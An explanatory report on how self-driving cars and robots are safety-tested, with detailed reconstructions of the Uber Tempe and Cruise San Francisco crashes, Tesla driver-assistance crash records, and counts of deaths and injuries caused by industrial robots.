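# Risk and pre-deployment testing in autonomous driving and human-robot interaction

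## Safety-critical autonomous systems and how they are tested

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, destroy valuable property or severely damage the environment. Airliners, pacemakers and nuclear power stations are long-standing examples. Self-driving cars and robots that work near people are newer ones, and they add a difficulty because their software chooses the next action many times a second, in streets and workplaces that other people are using.

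Autonomous driving and human-robot interaction have separate engineers, regulators and journals, but much the same physical problem. In both, a heavy object moves close to a person whose next action is uncertain. An impact may come only a second or two after the first sign of trouble, which is often too little time for a human supervisor to notice, understand and step in.

### Levels of driving automation

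*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary for cars and defines six levels of driving automation. The table lists the levels and describes the division of labour roughly as NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains it to the public.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the human does |
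|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or steps in for a moment in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, within set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives, within set conditions | Rides |
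| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives on all roads, in all conditions | Rides |

The most important division for safety is between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 1 and 2 are commonly called driver assistance, although SAE uses that term only for Level 1. At these levels, the system helps with steering and braking, while a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. From Level 3 up, the hardware and software form an automated driving system, which does all of the driving within set conditions, and nobody has to watch the road. These conditions are the roads, places, speeds and weather that the designers had in mind, and engineers call them the system's "operational design domain".

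Product names do not reliably indicate a system's level of automation. Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature is Level 2. Mercedes-Benz offered a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams, at up to 64 km/h, but removed it in January 2026 in favour of a forthcoming Level 2 feature. Waymo's driverless taxis, which serve particular cities, are Level 4. The newer Tesla Cybercab lacks the usual steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, which rules out any level that relies on the occupant to take over driving. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the notice that opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified the car.

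SAE assigns an automation level to whichever feature is engaged, so one car can be at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 a minute later. The level also depends on the role each party is supposed to play. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver under SAE's scheme. This keeps the definitions clear, but a level doesn't indicate how well the human or the machine performs. SAE doesn't count automatic emergency braking as driving automation because it acts only for a moment and leaves the rest of the driving to the driver.

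### Robots near people

With robots, it helps to start from what stands between the machine and the people.

The classic industrial robot arm stands behind a fence on a factory floor. It repeats a programmed path, often fast and with a heavy load, and opening the gate stops it. Safety depends mostly on the fence, so the people most at risk are those who must go inside to repair or program the arm.

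A collaborative arm works without a fence and is usually lighter and slower than a fenced one. It limits its force, slows down or stops when someone comes close or touches it. Its safety depends on the job as well as the arm, since the same arm may hold a foam block in one factory and a blade in another. This is why the term "collaborative robot application" refers to a task, one in which a robot and a person share a workspace without a fence.

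Mobile robots bring hazards wherever they go, whether they carry goods through warehouses or inspect places that are unpleasant or dangerous for people. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. One of its cases is a wheeled robot that patrols a railway line looking for landslips. The robot must also deal with trespassers, which human-operated systems can often do better.

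Humanoid robots combine moving arms with a base that walks on two legs. Cutting the power makes most machines safer, but a humanoid needs power to balance, so an emergency stop may make it fall on the person who pressed the button.

### The test problem

In a test case used in several papers from Stanford, a car approaches a crosswalk and a pedestrian at the side of the road may step out. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, start the car 35 m from the crosswalk at 11.2 m/s (about 40 km/h). The pedestrian starts 2 m away, walking at 1 m/s.

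At constant speed, the car reaches the crosswalk in 3.1 seconds. If it brakes immediately, it can stop in time with a gentle deceleration of 1.8 m/s². If it starts braking two seconds later, it must brake hard, at 5.0 m/s². After two and a half seconds, it needs 9.0 m/s², about the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes such tests in general terms that apply to robots as well as cars. The *system* is what is being tested, here the car with its sensors, software and brakes. The *environment* is the rest of the scene, here the road, crosswalk and pedestrian. A *disturbance* is anything that varies between runs and that the system does not control. In the version of the crosswalk test in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the disturbance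 at each time step consists of six numbers. Two are the pedestrian's forward and sideways acceleration, and the other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

Write *x* for the whole sequence of disturbances in a run. If the car and the scene stay the same, *x* fixes everything that happens, so a simulator amounts to a function *f* that turns *x* into a history of states *s*:

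*s* = *f*(*x*)

At ten steps a second, three seconds of approach make *x* a list of 180 numbers. Nobody can try every combination.

The *disturbance model*, *p*(*x*), is a probability distribution over disturbance sequences *x*. The *requirement*, ψ, is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A *failure* is a run that violates the requirement, written *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ.

Good requirements are harder to write than they look. A requirement for a crosswalk might be that "the distance between car and pedestrian is always greater than zero". A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies this, and a pedestrian who walks into the side of a stationary car violates it. Engineers can rule out the parked car by also requiring that something good eventually happens, for instance that the car gets near its destination within 100 seconds. It is harder to account for who is to blame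 for a collision. Stanford AI Lab, in an overview of the field, points to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a scheme that turns rules of the road into formal statements, including that right of way is "given, not taken".

With the pieces in place, a tester can look for any *x* at all that makes the car fail, which is falsification. Or the tester can look for the most probable *x* that does so. Or the tester can ask how often the car fails when disturbances follow the model, which is the failure probability:

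P(fail) = E[ 1{*f*(*x*) ∉ ψ} ]

The term in brackets is 1 for a run that fails and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over sequences drawn from *p*. For a car in a city, falsification alone is too easy to be informative. As Anthony Corso says in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash". For example, someone could leap out from behind a van too late for any brakes to prevent a collision.

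Estimated failure probabilities depend heavily on *p*, which the modeller chooses. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the pedestrian's acceleration a standard deviation of 1 m/s². An earlier paper on the crosswalk scenario, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), uses a variance of 0.1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. If the units match and both models are normal distributions centred on zero, the pedestrian accelerates forward by more than 1 m/s² in about one time step in six under the later model, and in about one in 1,300 under the earlier one, even with the larger variance. The same car would therefore get very different failure probabilities under the two models. Neither model should be treated as a measurement of real pedestrians, and the 2019 paper leaves a more realistic one to future work.

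Sensor error matters in the same way. The 2020 paper tests the scene with a typical position error of 0.2 m and again with 1 m. At 1 m, the failures it describes include some in which measurement errors make the car misjudge where the pedestrian is.

### Why testing the parts is not enough

A carmaker can test a pedestrian detector on a million recorded images and a braking controller on a rig. Both tests are useful, but the requirement that the car must not hit pedestrians concerns the car and the pedestrians together, as Corso and colleagues note, so testing it has to include both.

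One difficulty is that errors tolerable in separate components can combine to cause a failure. Suppose a detector passes its test by locating pedestrians to within half a metre, and the planning software, tested on perfect position data, passes by yielding to anyone within half a metre of the kerb. When the two are used together, a pedestrian 30 cm from the kerb can register as 80 cm away, and the car does not yield. Stanford AI Lab lists such emergent behaviour, along with bugs and missing requirements, among the problems that testing a whole prototype can reveal.

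Testing on recorded images leaves out feedback, because the images stay the same whatever the car does. On a street, a pedestrian may take a slowing car as an invitation to step out, or wait if the car creeps forward. The car's action changes what its sensors pick up next, so a small early error can lead it into situations that the recordings never contained. Similarly, a worker who learns that a collaborative robot arm always stops may start reaching across its path.

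Corso and colleagues allow the likelihood of a disturbance to depend on the current state, written *p*(*x* | *s*), so that a modelled pedestrian can respond to what the car is doing. If the model leaves out the state, pedestrians step out in front of an accelerating car as often as in front of a braking one. Including the state requires knowing how people actually respond, which may change once they are used to driverless cars.

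Component tests are still useful. In the Stanford HAI article, Corso calls "compositional validation" the most exciting direction for the field. The idea is to learn how each component, such as perception, fails and use that knowledge to strengthen conclusions about the whole system.

### White-box and black-box testing

Testers also have to choose between white-box and black-box methods. White-box methods work from a mathematical model of the system's internals. In the best case, they provide formal verification, a proof that no disturbance the model allows can cause a failure. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. The tester chooses an input *x*, runs the simulator, checks the requirement, and repeats.

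A proof of safety is better than testing, but neural networks are often too large to verify. In a common design, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and the network follows one linear formula for each pattern of active and inactive units. With 300 units there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. A proof has to cover all of them, although clever methods can rule out many at once. Researchers have proved safety properties for small networks, but Corso and colleagues judge that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large and need black-box testing. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) also uses black-box methods because they apply to a wider range of systems, particularly neural networks. Even a proof about the car would depend on how well the proof's model of the surroundings matched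 the street.

Another advantage of black-box testing is that an outsider can do it. In work on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft, researchers controlled the simulator only through the seeds of its random number generators and still found near-collisions. A company could let a regulator run this kind of test without revealing its system's design.

Testing cannot guarantee that a system is safe, since a system can complete ten thousand runs without a collision and still collide in the next one. More runs increase confidence, but slowly if failures are rare. Search algorithms can find failures faster, but Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how confident anyone can be in a system's safety when the search has found none.

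Engineers can use both formal verification and testing on one machine, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both. The nuclear inspection robot that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe has a separate safety agent, which is software that monitors for violations and takes corrective action. Engineers formally verify that agent. This division seems sensible, although the proof applies only to the agent and the rest of the robot still needs testing.

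### Kinds of evidence

The regulators at the British workshop wanted simulation, physical tests and real-world trials, with trials in restricted settings before any wider release. Simulation can show which disturbances make a system fail and, if the disturbance model is accurate, how often. Physical tests check whether the real machine behaves like the simulated one, and how hard it hits. Road trials usually come late because they expose people to the risk being tested. Once a fleet is in service, its crash records can be compared with those of human drivers, but only after a great many miles. Investigators can establish why a particular machine hurt a particular person, which can't be learned from crash rates. Injury records give an idea of how many people get hurt and in what kinds of work. Models and surveys of when to deploy address the remaining questions of how much risk people should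 accept, or will accept, and how soon.

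## Investigations of deaths and severe injuries in automated driving

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is the fullest public account of a death in automated driving. The NTSB is an independent agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents and does not assign blame. Its investigators used the logs that Uber's software kept in the car and checked the logged speeds against separate recordings from Volvo's electronics.

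### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was travelling at about 72 km/h along a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, under the control of an automated driving system that Uber was still developing. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road more than 100 m from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h, and she died at the scene.

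The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 m away, and the system tracked her from then on. The problem was how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
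| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software used an object's classification and recent movements to predict where it would go. Each class had a typical goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, however, the software discarded the earlier movements and treated the object as new. A new object has no known velocity, so the software predicted that the pedestrian would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane. It never predicted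 that she would cross the road, although she walked across most of it.

The software also never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB traced this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks. Even the right classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing only from their observed velocity, and only if the classification stayed the same.

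With 1.2 seconds left before the impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held back the brakes for one second to check that the hazard was real and to give the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The operator got no warning when the delay began. When it ended, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before the impact.

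A rough calculation suggests that removing the delay alone would have changed little. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But the system limited how fast braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, and the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. The four seconds lost to misclassification mattered more. Uber later removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³.

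The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, got a similar result in a track test using a dummy pushing a bicycle. An ordinary Volvo would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed than Uber's car did.

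### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera in the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

She would probably have had time to stop if she had been watching. At the same hour four nights later, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 m away. A driver doing 72 km/h who took a slow three seconds to react would cover 60 m before braking and about 22 m while braking, for a total of about 82 m, well short of 107 m. Herzberg is visible in the dashcam video for only about two seconds, but investigators who visited the site found that people could see considerably further than the camera had.

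The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It also cited Herzberg's crossing, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's thin oversight of testing.

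Uber had good reason to expect operators to be inattentive. In the ten months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it checked the camera footage only occasionally. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's footage. In autumn 2017, the company had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager.

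A fairly simple test could have exposed the technical fault. Uber already trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that crossed away from crosswalks, a hazard that its software did not allow for. Road testing had not exposed the fault, although the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. In 33 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had struck Uber's.

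Simulation would have helped only if it included perception errors. A simulator that always gives the planning software a correct "pedestrian" label never triggers the loss of tracking history. One that varied the label could have found the problem quickly. After the crash, Uber replayed the scene in simulation with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

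### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one struck a woman and dragged her along the road. She survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

Most of what outsiders know about the Cruise robotaxi crash comes from a Cruise filing (2024) containing a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline and draws safety lessons that were outside the scope of the lawyers' review.

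The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there at 35 km/h, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She tumbled over the Nissan and landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The robotaxi was then 6.5 m away and travelling at 30 km/h. It sent its first braking command half a second later and had barely slowed when it hit her.

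The vehicle's front wheel ran over her, and the vehicle stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again, dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h, and made its final stop 8.8 seconds after first contact.

The car set off again because its software misjudged where it had been hit. The car was meant to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to move to the outermost lane, out of traffic, after a less severe collision. The software inferred the point of impact from the woman's last tracked position. She was so close to the front of the car that the relevant lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact.

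The second error was in the car's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, so it had no need to move. If the software had got either the impact or the map right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Otherwise, according to the lawyers, it might have dragged her up to 30 m.

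### Before and after the collision

The dragging is the clearest failure because an ordinary driver would not have done it. Exponent estimated that a human needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to a person landing in the lane, and then more than a second to brake, so a human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened.

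Koopman argues that the robotaxi's earlier driving was also poor. It sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan already showed that the two might collide, but the software checked only for collisions with the robotaxi itself.

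Exponent's conclusions are hard to reconcile. It calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely by commanding the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before contact. It also wrote that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which happened two seconds before that deadline. The published analysis has many redactions, and the redacted material may explain the discrepancy. Based on the published numbers, a system that braked when a person was struck in the next lane could have stopped in time.

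Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. Koopman thinks waiting briefly for their advice would have been worth blocking the lane. He suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis in San Francisco may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly.

Some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". The whole sequence was certainly unlikely, but testers did not have to imagine all of it, because a person on the ground against the front bumper is a foreseeable result of hitting a pedestrian, whatever came before. Placing a dummy in that position on a test track could have shown whether the software located the impact correctly and whether the car then stayed still.

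A simulation could easily have missed the dragging if its requirement only forbade contact, because the run would have failed at the first touch and there would have been no reason to continue it. To find the dragging, a tester would have had to keep the simulation running and add another requirement, for instance that a car that has hit a person does not move until someone has checked where the person is.

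### What the company's review found

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Journalists saw a version that ended before the robotaxi hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

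The lawyers did not find that anyone had intended to deceive regulators. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" mentality. However, their clients were Cruise and GM, and they did not interview the regulators who said that Cruise had kept the dragging from them. Smith (2024), an expert on automated driving law, pointed out that the review covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. Koopman recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. On that assumption, the most trustworthy parts are the admissions that hurt the company, such as the map error and the mistaken side impact, while the finding about intent deserves more caution.

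### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are both driver assistance systems. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing the highway, and the car's driver died. Neither the car nor its driver had braked. In March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a Model X on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier at about 114 km/h. The driver, who had a game active on their phone, died. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that involved driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

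Crashes like these need two failures. The car makes a mistake, and the driver does not correct it in time. Roughly:

crashes per km = (dangerous errors per km) × (share of errors the driver misses)

The two factors are linked. If an update halves the car's errors but drivers relax and miss twice the share of those that remain, the crash rate stays the same. A test of the car alone measures only the first factor. To measure the second, testers need real drivers who have used the system long enough to get bored. The Tempe operator had completed her route 73 times in autonomous mode.

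A driverless car has no human driver to correct its mistakes, so its own system must handle every error, including whatever follows a collision. Cruise's system failed to handle what followed a collision. Uber's test car had the weaknesses of both driverless and human-supervised cars. Its software was supposed to do all the driving, but in the worst emergencies the car relied on a person to notice the danger unprompted and act within about a second.

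Human supervision can also make it hard to determine who was driving. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). The NTSB later found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Anyone relying on the driver's account alone would have misidentified the cause of the crash. Law360 calls the system Autopilot, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it FSD.

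### What redacted records hide

Most crashes get no such investigation. The main public source on them is the reports that companies must file with NHTSA when a crash meets certain conditions and the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 reported crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, the most in any month. Four were fatal, and none of the four had been publicly linked to Autopilot or FSD before. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a Tesla that crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. Tesla had told the regulator that driver assistance was engaged, but some details are blacked out in the public record. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added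 three deaths from the same federal records.

The phrase "Autopilot or FSD" in these headlines reflects the public's limited information. Outsiders often can't tell which feature was on, what the car did in the last seconds or whether the driver tried to intervene. In the Texas case, the decisive fact was the position of the accelerator pedal. If a record shows only that the system was "engaged", the car may have steered across a median by itself or the driver may have overridden it.

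Waymo's crash reports can be misleading without their descriptions. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's description of a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach, with only the date and street names redacted. According to Waymo, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle flew into the front of a stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. Without the description, it would look as if the robotaxi had seriously injured the cyclist. Investigators could check Waymo's account against witnesses and video.

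Tesla Death, a website that compiles press reports, attributes 104 deaths to Autopilot and six to FSD. Its entry for the Texas crash still has a headline about a driver "on autopilot". Unofficial lists like this are useful for finding cases, but a death's inclusion is not evidence that the automation caused the crash.

### Deaths involving driverless vehicles

As of early December 2026, no published investigation appears to have found that a vehicle driving without a human supervisor caused a death by its own behaviour. Herzberg's death does not count because the test car had an operator, and the woman in San Francisco survived.

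People have died in crashes that involved driverless vehicles. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The Cruise crash began in a similar way, but these facts don't show that the Waymo was at fault. Tesla Death also lists a pedestrian killed by a "self-driving Tesla" in California in October 2026. The site classes this as an Autopilot death, which would mean that a driver was supposed to be supervising, but the listing has too little detail to establish whether the car was driverless.

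The absence of such a finding is only weak evidence of safety. The NTSB took 20 months to complete its Tempe report, so the cause of a recent death may not be known yet. Driverless fleets are also still small compared with the number of human drivers, and a company may have a good record only because its cars have driven relatively little.

### Mechanism and frequency

Case investigations are best at showing how a failure happened. Neither Uber's nor Cruise's system had a broken sensor or a computer fault that explained the crash. Each worked as designed, in a situation its designers had not properly provided for. By reconstructing the crashes, investigators found specific weaknesses that other developers can test for, such as a tracker that discards an object's history when its classification changes, or sensors that cannot locate a person very close to the bumper.

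Investigations can't show how often such failures happen. The San Francisco crash was the first in which a Cruise vehicle injured a pedestrian, after more than 8 million km of driving. One event in that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 1.4 million km to one in 300 million km. Tesla's record month of 236 crashes is also hard to interpret without knowing how far drivers travelled with the system on. The system could have been getting worse, or people could have been using it more.

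Frequency also matters when engineers decide what to change. Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent needless emergency braking, which can also kill, though the delay looks indefensible after the Tempe crash. According to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, two Teslas came to a complete stop on freeways before the impacts. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a 1.6 km loop. An investigation of one death can show that earlier braking would have prevented it, but whether a car that brakes more readily saves lives overall depends on how often it brakes needlessly, how fast it is going, and what is behind it.

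## Deaths and injuries caused by robots

People had been dying in accidents with factory robots for almost 40 years before the Tempe crash. The public accounts of these deaths are much shorter than the NTSB's report on Tempe and mostly describe a different kind of failure. Typically, someone steps within reach of a machine that still has power, and the machine continues operating.

### Flat Rock, 1979

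Robert Williams, 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. A five-storey machine there used one-ton carts with mechanical arms to store castings on racks and retrieve them. In January 1979, the machine was apparently giving wrong counts of the parts in stock, so Williams climbed a rack to fetch some by hand. The arm of a cart hit him in the head and killed him, according to The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983). The machine kept running, and half an hour passed before anyone found him. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, describes this as the first robot-related death in the country.

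Williams's family sued the robot's manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, they claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded them $10 million. Litton denied that its equipment was at fault and settled for less. It then tried to recover the money from Ford, which it said had promised to keep everyone out of the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected Litton's claim because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such losses. The court did not have to decide whether Ford had broken its promise.

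The opinion calls the machine "malfunctioning" without describing the fault. The faults described at the trial were wrong stock counts and slow work. These faults explain why Williams was on the rack, but the arm could hit him only because the machine still had power.

### The first federal investigation, 1984

On 21 July 1984, a 34-year-old man was operating a die-casting system in Michigan. Its robot took a casting out of one machine, dipped it in a tank and put it into a press, in a programmed 27-step cycle of about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate ran along two sides of the robot's working area. The operator probably went over, under or around the rail. He may have wanted to clear scrap metal from the floor, since an air gun lay beside him.

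CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) describes the death of a die-casting operator whom co-workers found pinned between the back of a robot and a steel pole, which had been installed as a safety device to limit the arm's movement. The robot had stalled against him and kept pressing on his chest, and he died five days later. He had 15 years' experience in die casting and had taken a week-long robotics course a month before the accident. Co-workers had previously seen him inside the robot's working area while it was running and had warned him. The investigators thought that he was overconfident, that the rail around the working area was better at preventing accidental entry than deliberate entry, and that nobody had recognised the danger of the gap between the robot and the pole. The employer later replaced the rail with a chain-link fence.

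Fences don't always keep people away from robots. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes a 1981 accident in Japan in which a maintenance worker named Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power. He then accidentally set the robot moving, and it crushed him.

### Goseong, 2026

On 21 September 2026, a robot that stacks goods on pallets developed a fault at a food plant in Goseong, South Korea. Two workers went into its working area to check it. One came out and, believing the other had left too, pressed the reset button. The robot restarted and crushed the second man between its arm and a pallet, according to a company disclosure reported in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026). The man, who was in his forties and worked for a contractor, died four days later.

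South Korea's labour ministry found that nobody had applied lockout and tagout, 최 (2026) reported in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*. Lockout means cutting a machine's power and padlocking the switch, and tagout means attaching a label that explains why. Each person who goes in usually fits their own lock and keeps the key, so the machine can't restart until the last person has come out. If the second man had put his own lock on the switch, his colleague's mistake would have been harmless. The ministry also found that the dead man's normal job was driving a forklift, not maintaining robots. The police and the ministry were still investigating why he was checking one.

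### Forty-one deaths

Layne's study is the main attempt to count deaths caused by robots in the United States. It uses the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news reports and government files. The census codes the cause of each injury but had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided" and read each match to check that a robot was involved.

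The search found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile robots. In 32 cases, the robot was described as making contact with the person while moving under its own power. Twenty-four deaths occurred during maintenance. Of the 17 descriptions that specified the kind of maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. These tasks are short, so a worker may be tempted to skip the lock. The totals imply that at least 15 deaths involved both maintenance and a robot moving under its own power, but the study doesn't report the exact number.

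Layne treats the maintenance count as a minimum because many descriptions were short, especially in the early years. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones. The increase may only reflect better descriptions, since the share that specified the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%.

The number of deaths shows no clear trend, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the last 13. Counts this small are statistically compatible with anything from a fall of about 40% in the underlying rate to a doubling. Worldwide, annual installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If American factories followed a roughly similar pattern, the risk per robot probably fell, but Layne does not calculate a rate.

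### Injuries that people survive

Deaths are a small part of the harm robots cause. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Ohio's state insurance system, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. A keyword search found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each one and kept 1,076.

About 85% of the claims were "medical-only", meaning that the worker needed treatment but missed no more than seven days of work. Cuts and bruises were the most common injuries. The median claim cost $532, but the mean was $7,718 because a few claims were very large. Claims by six workers who could never work again made up about half of the $8.3 million total.

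Many of the injuries had little to do with a robot's movements. About a fifth of the claims came from overexertion and similar strains, such as from lifting parts while loading a machine, and another tenth from falls, slips and trips. In 202 cases, the reviewers judged that the robot had no power at the time.

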